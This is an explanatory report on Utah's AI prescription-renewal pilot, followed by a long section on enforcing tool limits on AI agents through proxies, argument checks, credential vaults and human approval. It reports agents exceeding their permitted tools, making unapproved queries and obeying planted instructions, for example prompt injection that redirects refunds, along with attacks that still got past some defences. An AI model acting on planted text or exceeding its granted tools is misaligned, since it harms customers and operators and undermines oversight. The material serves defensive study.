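TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the disputed cases, the first doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. These cases were not necessarily dangerous, but some could have been, because a missing result might have shown that the drug had become unsafe.

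The 97% figure is less informative than the 91% because only disputed cases went to a second doctor, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If the second doctor had also read the 655 approved cases, they might have disputed some of them. The share that both doctors would approve is therefore at most 91%, and could be much lower.

A fairer test would give the second doctor a random mixture of approved and disputed cases without revealing the first doctor's decision. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, claims that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The same test would check this claim, which the published percentages can't support. In the only cases where two doctors' readings are reported, the doctors disagreed about two-thirds of the time. The state may have other data.

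Nobody seems to have published the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase one, so if the state followed the agreement, the results cover no more than 250 patients. If each patient made one request, there would be at most 180 recommended renewals. Chance alone could then move the 91% by about four points either way, and the real uncertainty may be larger.

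The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewers might not have known about it. They may also have leaned towards the AI's recommendation, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

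Before the launch, Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, whose authors include both Doctronic founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. This was weak evidence for renewals, because choosing a treatment for a sore throat differs from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a critique in *JAMA Health Forum*, also describes the evidence before launch as limited.

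The referrals that doctors found too cautious, 31% of the total, took up patients' time and made extra work for doctors. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state's office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it. That seems right, because a system that refers fewer cases will probably also miss more of the patients who need a doctor. After any substantial tuning, the earlier reviews would no longer apply to the system in use, so some of the review should start again.

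### What a run of clean reviews proves

Suppose phase one ends without a single serious error. The true error rate might still be above zero, since a system that makes rare mistakes can get through 250 cases by luck. If its chance of a serious error is p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that is still reasonably possible after a run with no errors. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

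| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors that rate would cause in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, so a system with 250 clean cases may well make far fewer than 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals, but the reviews alone can't show that. Whether 1.2% would be acceptable depends partly on how often doctors make the same mistakes, and the pilot has no comparison group to measure this.

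The top two rows matter because the 250 patients are spread over about 190 drugs, little more than one each. Most requests will probably be for a few common drugs, such as lisinopril, and some drugs may get no reviews. If five patients renew apixaban in phase one and all goes well, the bound for apixaban alone is still 45%. Even 1,000 patients would average only about five per drug. A reviewer can learn something about one blood-pressure drug from evidence about another, but little about a blood thinner.

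The calculation also assumes that doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper bound on the serious error rate after 250 clean reviews is about 2.4%. The cases may not be independent either. A system that overlooks one drug interaction will overlook it in every patient with that combination, and the 250 patients might not include anyone taking those drugs together.

The agreement's numbers are reasonable for finding common faults but can't rule out rare, serious ones. A state that wanted more assurance could count reviews separately for each group of drugs and keep requiring a doctor's approval for the riskiest, while letting the system renew antihistamines on its own much earlier. The 2,250 reviews Dinsmore describes would have come closer to this than the agreement does.

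### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to call for the program's immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts doses and checks for side effects and new interactions, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

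The state declined the next day. It said that the pilot already operated at the usual standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it didn't meet safety benchmarks. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data. It also noted that the board's role is advisory and objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) quotes Pavelle as saying Doctronic was "participating in the process as designed".

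The reply is a good answer to the demand for an immediate halt but a weaker one to the board's underlying concern, since the approval it relies on ends with phase one. The board's argument also has a gap, because doctors don't always reassess a patient before renewing a prescription. The state describes ordinary practices in which a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little individual review. The AI's questions may be more thorough than that, though they are less thorough than an appointment, where someone can take the patient's blood pressure.

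Stanford Law School notes that an easy renewal, even a correct one, removes a prompt for patients to see their doctor. Doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in, and may find other problems during the visit. The agreement partly preserves this prompt by limiting repeated renewals.

Relations between the state's AI office and the board have since improved. Zach Boyd, who runs the office, told Fierce Healthcare that the two had formed a joint working group. Other doctors remained uneasy, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

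### The outside security test

The state also received a report from outside testers who had tried to misuse the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, says only that the testers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users".

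That conclusion doesn't fully answer a security test, which is about people who aren't typical users. Several of the pilot's checks should still help against them. The identity check makes it harder to open several accounts, Surescripts provides a record that the patient can't edit, and the block on controlled drugs removes much of the reward for cheating. The remaining risk is mostly false answers. A patient who wants a renewal can deny side effects to either the AI or a doctor, but may find it easier to try again with different answers when no person is listening. Doctronic could have a doctor handle any repeat request after a refusal.

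The same page reports that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk as none, minor or minor-to-moderate in the cases where its doctors and the AI disagreed. This is encouraging, but three months is a short time to detect harm that builds up slowly, and a patient who becomes ill may not connect the illness with a renewal.

### Access to full medical records

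Surescripts can show that a patient has been getting a drug, but usually not why a doctor might want to stop it. The reasons may be in the full medical record, which can include laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a hospital stay. If a hospital doctor tells a patient to stop taking a drug but nobody cancels the prescription, Surescripts may still list it as active, and a patient who misunderstood the doctor may ask to renew it.

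Critics therefore wanted Doctronic to obtain these records. In its memorandum of 6 May, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options:

| Option | What happens if the patient's record is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Require the record | The patient must have a free video appointment with a clinician, or gets no AI renewal |
| Encourage access to the record | The patient can decline both the record search and the appointment, but Doctronic asks why |
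| Leave the pilot unchanged | The AI renews without it |

The office recommended encouragement rather than a strict requirement, which it argued would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that others already renew prescriptions with incomplete information. Telehealth companies often do so, and in an emergency a Utah pharmacist can supply up to 30 days of a drug that is not a controlled substance, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

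The memorandum acknowledges the weakness of that comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, but the AI has only a conversation. The memorandum also notes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

The memorandum's case for a soft rule has two further problems. It rests partly on doctors reviewing every renewal in phase one, but patients would continue to decline the record search in phases two and three. It also rests on the drug list already excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin for diabetes, for which the memorandum itself says kidney tests are relevant, and levothyroxine, whose dose doctors normally adjust using thyroid tests.

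The office proposed stricter rules for some drugs. It proposed that Doctronic drop flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations, and refer the case to a doctor if any answer is worrying. These patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit at around 90 days, then twice a year. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would have to see a doctor at 60 days and every three months after that.

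For the blood thinners, this is close to the strict option the office rejected for the whole list. It seems the better approach because it inconveniences patients for whom a missing result could be fatal and spares those who only want an allergy tablet. The state's slides list the removal of one drug, clearer procedures for certain others, and better requirements for records and continuity of care. It isn't clear from the slides whether Doctronic adopted every detail.

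Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's AI can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. A recent reading from the patient's record or a home monitor would partly solve this. Doctronic could require patients without a recent reading to see a doctor, which seems fair for a drug meant to lower blood pressure.

### Responsibility for a wrong renewal

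The agreement protects Doctronic from state enforcement but preserves injured patients' right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, so a patient would need more than 50 in six months to raise the cap above $200. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and its slides list changes to clarify liability.

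An AI renewal can still name a doctor as the prescriber, but the state has agreed not to discipline a doctor who only lent their name and relied on the AI, provided they didn't deal with the patient. That removes one of the usual reasons for the doctor to be careful. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says courts haven't decided whether the company takes on the doctor's responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance covering the AI. Insurance would help an injured patient collect damages, but the patient would still have to prove that the renewal caused the injury.

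According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules, but it can't waive federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Companies are therefore relying on a position that the agency could change.

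### Utah's other pilots and the position in December 2026

Utah has since approved a system that starts treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams and gels to adults who may never have used them. The app can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne. The company says the AI uses photographs of the face and a structured medical history to choose from treatments approved in advance, and can't compose its own prescriptions.

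Doctors approve each of Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they review prescriptions daily, after they are issued. They then check a sample each week. The same calculation as before gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3% after 100 clean cases and about 0.5% after 600. These bounds are looser than Doctronic's, even though starting a drug is usually a bigger decision than continuing one. Testing fewer cases is defensible because an unsuitable acne cream is much less likely to cause lasting harm than an unsuitable blood thinner, and there are few treatments to test. Nolla's daily review also gives doctors a deadline, which Doctronic's agreement does not.

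The state approved two more pilots at about the same time. August AI will authorise routine renewals, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Neither pilot had begun by 8 October. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three new systems could eventually work without human review. Legion Health also has an agreement with the state, and Utah's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

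Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the state was bringing in outside evaluators with the October pilots. This partly answers the objection that the evidence had come from Doctronic's own doctors. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment. If they share records with the evaluators, it could be easier to find out what happened to patients after a renewal.

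The status of Doctronic's own pilot is less clear. It was still in phase one about seven months after it began, so either it had treated fewer than 250 patients or the state was still requiring doctors' approval after it had reached that number. No announcement of phase two, and no results later than May's, seem to have appeared by early December. The agreement was due to end on 24 October 2026, 12 months after its signing, unless the state granted the single extension of up to a year that Doctronic could request. The state doesn't appear to have published an extension.

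## Enforcing tool limits outside the model

Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't specify whether code or the model enforces most of its limits. Any operator has to decide this for each tool it gives an agent. Software can't enforce a rule like "this agent may issue refunds" until someone turns it into conditions a program can check.

A hypothetical support agent at an online shop has four tools, which let it read an order, issue a refund, change a delivery address and send an email. Customers log in before they chat with it.

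### Narrowing what each tool can do

The broadest limit is the list of tools the model receives. If a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, the shop's software can give the agent the order tool and leave out the other three. If the customer then asks for a refund, the software has to detect the change of subject and add the refund tool, or the agent can't help.

The operator can also control when the agent may use a tool. The shop might require the agent to read an order before refunding it, and refuse address changes once the parcel has left the warehouse. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes permissions that expire after a set time or number of uses, and software that withdraws the riskier tools when it detects an attack.

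Limits can also apply to a tool call's arguments, the values the model fills in, such as an order number or an amount. For example, the shop's code can take an email's recipient from the customer's account instead of letting the model choose it. Planted text then can't redirect the message, though it may still change the wording.

A tool can also return only the fields a task needs, so the agent can't leak the rest. To tell a customer where a parcel is, the agent needs the delivery status and expected date, but not the phone number, staff notes or ten earlier orders. Without the earlier orders, though, the agent can't notice that this is the customer's sixth missing parcel of the year unless the code counts missing parcels and returns the number.

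If the support agent uses a second agent to write its emails, the operator has to decide which permissions the second agent inherits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes authority that only narrows as it passes from the customer and operator to an agent and its helpers. The writing agent should therefore be able to email this customer about this order, but not issue refunds.

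Agents don't reliably keep to such divisions unless something enforces them. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a group of agents that researched drug side effects and needed approval before querying a US government database. In 15 runs without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved queries. In 15 runs with a program checking each query, they made no unapproved queries. Their answers were correct in every run, with or without enforcement. Enforcement raised the average running time from 59 to 67 seconds, because the agents tended to ask for approval only after a query was refused.

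### Writing out the refund rule

For the refund tool, the shop could allow a call only if:

- the order belongs to the logged-in customer
- the money goes back to the payment method that paid for the order
- the amount is no more than the customer paid, and no more than $100
- nobody has already refunded the order.

Refund requests above $100 go to a staff member, and the software refuses any call that fails any of the other conditions. Each condition stops a different kind of bad refund.

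| What the agent requests | How it could happen | Condition that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A refund on a stranger's order | The customer types someone else's order number | Own order |
| A refund to a new gift card | Someone has planted text in a delivery note | Original payment method |
| $600 instead of $60 | The model makes a slip | Amount cap |
| A second refund for one parcel | The customer opens another chat | Once per order |

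All four are correctly formatted calls to a tool the agent is allowed to use, so a check on the tool's name alone would let them all through. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) measured how coarse such a check is by assembling 285 unauthorised calls and adding one kind of check at a time.

| Check | Additional calls stopped, out of 285 |
|---|---|
| May the agent use this tool? | 31 |
| Do the values come from an approved source? | 23 |
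| Is this the right stage of the task? | 113 |
| Has the agent already used up this permission? | 113 |

Five calls got past all four checks. Li and colleagues added the wrong-stage calls and the repeated calls to the collection themselves, so the two figures of 113 don't measure how often such calls happen. The top row is still worrying, because a list of permitted tools stopped only about one bad call in nine.

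The conditions are reliable only if the facts they depend on are accurate. In Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues' *LEANGUARD* (2026), a program that checks tool calls looks up an order's owner in the live database and ignores any claim about it in the model's output or a tool result. A planted note that the customer has already agreed has no effect.

The once-per-order condition is easy to get wrong. If the software records a refund only after the payment company confirms it, a lost reply leaves no record and a second attempt pays the customer twice. LeanGuard records the refund before it sends the call and keeps the record while the outcome is unknown. The drawback is that a customer whose refund did fail has to wait for someone to investigate.

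The rule will also refuse some refunds that customers deserve. A customer who finds two faulty items in the same order a week apart gets money back only for the first. The shop could instead limit total refunds on an order to the price paid, which allows the second refund but gives a dishonest customer another chance to claim. Customers who have closed the card they paid with need help from staff.

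Commercial products already enforce rules of this kind. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway, outside the agent's own code, that checks every call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule meant to let one user, John, issue refunds of $500 or less. The rule as written requires an amount *below* 500, so the gateway would refuse John a refund of exactly $500. It also has no condition on the order, the payment method or the number of refunds. A teaching example doesn't need these conditions, but a shop that copied the rule would let John refund the same order repeatedly.

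An operator can test a new cap against past calls before adopting it. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) reports a simulated refund agent that handled 200 requests and proposed 847 actions. The policy allowed 423, refused 312 and sent 112 to a person. A replay of the record showed that a cap of $1,000 instead of $500 would have allowed 89 of the 312 refused actions. The replay doesn't show whether those 89 were deserved, or what customers would ask for once they learned of the higher cap.

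### A proxy that checks each call

A proxy is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The agent sends each call to the proxy, which looks up the relevant facts, applies the policy, and either forwards the call or returns a refusal. The proxy contains the agent only if the agent has no other way to reach the tools.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared a proxy with written instructions for limiting an agent's tools. The test used 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe and Slack, and 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its role. In one task, a person claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to process an urgent $5,000 refund. Uppala ran every task three times per model: with no restriction, with a prompt that named each permitted tool and forbade the rest, and with a proxy that removed the forbidden tools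 from the model's tool list.

| Model | No restriction | Permitted tools named in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. The zeros follow from the design, since the forbidden tools aren't on the list the model chooses from. The proxy also checks each call, in case planted text supplies the name of a hidden tool. The rates in the other columns are probably higher than the rates at which agents break such instructions in real use, because Uppala forced the models to pick a tool every time and made the forbidden one the best fit for the task. All three models are also much less capable than the best of late 2026. Still, naming the permitted tools in a prompt helped some models far more than others,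 and an operator couldn't have known this without testing.

Uppala also gave the models 140 ordinary requests that their permitted tools could handle. Switching from the prompt to the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1%, lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6% and hardly changed Claude's. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls, so the differences came from how the models behaved with a shorter list of tools. Llama still called a tool 71 times when given another 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Hiding a tool can therefore lead an agent to misuse the ones it has left. For example, the support agent might email the customer a promise of a refund if it has no refund tool.

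The proxy added a median delay of 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, far less than the time a model takes to respond. Uppala, an independent researcher, built the proxy and tested it alone.

This proxy wouldn't have stopped any of the four bad refunds, because the support agent's role includes the refund tool. To stop them, the proxy has to check arguments and past calls, as LeanGuard does. Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard's 45 rules for τ²-Bench, the customer service test, in a programming language that lets a computer verify proofs. They proved that the checker applies each rule exactly as written. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the company's policy. A language model helped translate the policy into rules, and people then corrected the translation by hand.

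Five Qwen models were tested with and without the checker. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 28 of 1,390 conversations without it, and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the checker refused calls without giving a reason. When it also gave the reason, success was 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be due to chance.

Some of the refusals were mistakes or stricter than necessary. Of the 1,702 calls the checker stopped, 72 ran into faults in the software that supplied its facts, and 164 broke only two rules that were tighter than the benchmark's policy. Sankar and colleagues later searched for a permitted version of 252 calls that had failed because of a wrong value, and found one for 88 of them. In 64 of those 88, the correction was to refund the original payment method.

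Stronger models can benefit from such checks. Palumbo and colleagues tested their checker, FORGE, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on τ²-Bench. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, since an agent that learns why a call failed can correct it before doing any damage. GPT-5.2's chance of completing an airline task in all four attempts rose from 34% to 62%, but Gemini's fell from 76% to 68%. The median check took less than a millisecond, and average running time changed by less than 7%.

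The drawbacks are much greater when the policy is stricter. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an older model, GPT-4o, on AgentDojo, where tool results contain planted instructions. In every row below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks the permitted tools from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
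| FORGE checks where each important value came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE blocks consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The strictest policy barely improves on the one above it and prevents agents from completing almost half of the tasks they could still do under that one. It would suit a support agent especially badly because most of its conversations include text from outsiders. LeanGuard had a similar result in a test where agents could only read data. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

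### A vault that holds the credential

An agent shouldn't be able to read the key that its requests to a payment company need. With a credential vault, the agent's software sends a request that names a stored connection, such as "payments", and contains no key. A separate system takes the key from the vault, adds it to the request and sends the request only to the web address registered for that connection. The response comes back without the key. PocketOS's agent couldn't have taken a token from an unrelated file if the token had existed only in a vault.

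Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a credential vault made by their employer, Corvic AI, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They ran 16 checks from inside the environment where the agent's code runs. A request to GitHub succeeded as a logged-in user, although the code making it contained no key. They then looked for the key in 20 system settings and 12 places where programs usually store credentials. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and to OpenAI's service, which rejected the request for lack of a key. They did not find the GitHub key in any of these tests, and all 16 checks had the expected result.

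Sixteen hand-picked checks can reveal an obvious leak but can't show that there are no others. The researchers didn't test what happens when an approved website redirects a request elsewhere, which is a natural way to try to steal a key. They reported that one connection failed because the vault put the key for an economic data service in the wrong part of the request, and the service refused it. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't get the data.

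A vault doesn't narrow the key's scope, so the agent can still request any refund the key permits. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to give each of eight threats a risk score out of 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with too much access fell only from 20 to 15.

### Permissions derived from the request

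A fixed refund rule applies to every conversation, so it allows more than any one customer has asked for. If a customer complains about one order, the rule lets the agent refund every other eligible order on that customer's account. ToolFence gives the agent a smaller set of permissions for each task and fixes them before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

Suppose a customer writes, "Please refund order 4471, the jacket never arrived." A separate model receives only this message and the operator's reviewed list of tools. It drafts a permission to refund order 4471 once. The order number must match the message exactly, and the amount must come from the order tool's result. The agent can freely choose some values, such as the wording of an email.

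The agent then reads the order, where someone has planted an instruction to refund order 9920 as well. If the agent obeys, ordinary code compares the call with the permission and blocks it because the order number doesn't match. A second refund of order 4471 fails too, because the permission allows only one call. When the agent needs a tool that the draft left out, another model, kept apart from the conversation, can grant a narrow extra permission.

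Li and colleagues compared their own defence, ToolFence, with 11 others. On AgentDojo with the Qwen3-max model, ToolFence cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 21.2% to zero, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On 200 of these tasks, the average time was 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 6.3 seconds with no defence, a 1.63-fold increase. CaMeL, an earlier system that also stopped every attack, increased the time 12.95-fold.

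In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% of the time when its value checks were removed. Without the extra permissions granted during a task, the agent completed 35.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 40.1% with no defence. Permissions fixed at the start are therefore often too narrow, because nobody can foresee every step.

An attacker can also exploit the extra permissions. In AgentLAB, a test that spreads an attack over many records, each step can look necessary for the job, so the reviewing model may approve permissions that are too broad. Attacks in this test still succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3%.

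The five calls that got past all four of ToolFence's checks came from a single task. The user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord", so the number in the calls matched the one in the request. This weakness matters more for a shop than for a personal assistant, because ToolFence treats the user's request as trustworthy and a shop's customer may be trying to cheat the shop. If a customer asks for a refund to a new gift card, permissions drawn from that message would allow it. The shop therefore has to apply its own refund rule first and use the customer's request only to narrow what that rule allows.

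### Why people approve by habit

Human approval is useful where a program lacks the facts. A member of staff can look at a photograph of a damaged parcel, or recognise that a $600 refund is for a customer who rang yesterday about the same problem. The person has to read the request, but the incentives discourage reading, because if one refund request in 500 is wrong, a clerk who approves everything without looking is right 99.8% of the time.

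The number of approval requests adds to the problem. The simulated refund agent in *Intent-Driven Computing* sent 112 actions to a person for every 200 customer requests. At that rate, a shop with 1,000 customer requests a day would need 560 approvals a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

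Many Claude Code users have arranged not to see permission requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear. People choose which accidents to report, so these counts don't show how often such accidents happen.

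People examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual actions, though most of those plan rejections may come from users who wanted the work done differently rather than users who spotted a danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for one decision on a whole plan instead of one at each step. However, a plan approved at the start can't include actions that planted text later leads the agent to take.

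The information shown in the request also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each use one of four screens to approve or refuse 12 actions, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
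| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Only 20 volunteers used each screen, so the difference between the bottom two rows could be chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, in 20-minute sessions where half the requests were unsafe. Staff who see one bad refund in 500, after a morning of good ones, will probably do worse.

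This is a reason to reserve human approval for checks that code can't do. A program can reliably compare a payment method with the one on the order, so a clerk shouldn't have to do it.

Operators seem to be removing human approval faster than they are writing rules to replace it. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, while 49% could audit every action an agent takes. When asked for their two main controls, only a quarter named an explicit definition of what the agent may do, making it the least common answer. An executive at Illumio, a security vendor, suggested that companies plan to tighten permissions once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

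### Harm within the limits

Suppose a customer falsely claims that a $60 parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The order is theirs, the money would go back to their card, the amount is under the cap and the order hasn't been refunded before. The proxy approves the call, the vault supplies the key, and the call matches the permission derived from the customer's message. Project Vend's agent lost money in much the same way, by setting prices it was authorized to set.

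Another condition may help, such as requiring the courier's record to show the parcel as lost. But a rule can use only facts that some system records, and it fails if the wrong person supplies them. Some of FORGE's airline rules depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling, which the customer can invent. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover a policy that permits an unsafe action.

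Harm can also come from a series of permitted steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Planted text gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent then sends to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem. The support agent could do something similar by reading the staff notes on an order and emailing them to the customer.

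Monitoring software can catch some of these cases by recording which data went into each file. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor and tested it with two small models. In 120 attacked runs per model, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary tasks. But when the records had gaps, the monitor had to block whatever it couldn't trace, and the agents finished only 76.7% of their ordinary tasks.

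Accumulated actions are harder to judge than single cases, and Surapani and colleagues name limits on them as one of the main unsolved problems in this field. If 300 customers each make the same false claim about a $60 parcel, every refund satisfies the rule. A daily cap limits the loss but doesn't identify which claims are false.

None of these mechanisms controls what the agent tells people, so an agent can still promise a $600 refund that the proxy would block. In the LeanGuard tests, attacks that worked through the reply alone succeeded in 30.2% of customer service and travel conversations with the checker, compared with 41.0% without it.

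The address tool has the same weakness as the refund tool. A thief who has taken over a customer's account can ask the agent to send a laptop the customer has ordered somewhere else. The order belongs to the account, the parcel hasn't left the warehouse and the request is the first of its kind, so the change goes through. The shop could ask the customer to confirm by email, but that won't help if the thief can read the email too.

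## What operators check before release

The request to send a customer's laptop to a thief meets every rule the shop wrote. If the shop doesn't find this gap in testing, it will probably find it after a few laptops have been stolen.

### How companies evaluate their agents

The most detailed evidence on current practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of California, Berkeley. It interviewed 20 teams and surveyed agent builders between April and November 2025. Of the 306 usable responses, 86 described agents that already served real users, in full production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so most results rest on fewer than 86 answers.

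| Finding | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 agents |
| The agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 agents |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 agents |
| Another language model checks it | 52% | 31 agents |
| Fixed rules check it | 42% | 31 agents |
| The team has no set of test cases with known answers | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

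The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to the harm it can do, so a ten-step limit can still allow serious damage. The support agent needs only two tool calls to refund a parcel, and the PocketOS agent deleted a database with a single request. A step limit mainly protects against errors that build up over a long job.

The 74% figure for human checking covers several practices. In some companies, experts compare the agent's answers with a reference set during development. In others, engineers approve each repair the agent proposes, or users judge the output. An employee who asked for a report can judge its quality, but a customer who receives too large a refund has no reason to point out the error.

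The interviewed teams without test cases relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons of versions on live users. Building test cases can take months, as it did for two teams that had to collect and label data. Another team adapts its agent so much for each client that one set of cases wouldn't fit them all. Some results also arrive late. A team whose agent helps doctors get insurers' approval for treatment learns of a mistake only when someone loses money or a patient has to wait.

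Many teams limit what the agent can access. One team's agent investigates faults and writes bug reports but can't change the production system. Three other teams apply fixed rules to an agent's changes in an isolated copy before the changes go live. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance.

These limits are sensible, but the interviewed teams ranked security below quality and treated measures such as read-only access as their security. Of the surveyed agents, 69% retrieve confidential data. The Agentforce flaws showed that an agent with read-only access can still leak records if it can send data out.

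Pan and colleagues recruited people through conferences, an online course and their own contacts, and warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. With only 31 answers, chance alone could move the 74% by about 15 points either way. The step counts may also be out of date, since the survey Zorz reported suggests many companies now require approval less often.

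### Five checks, from old cases to live refunds

In a staged release, an operator gives an agent more independence step by step, as evidence about its errors accumulates. Teams in the Berkeley study use versions of most of the checks below, though the study doesn't present them as one sequence. The table applies the checks to the shop's support agent.

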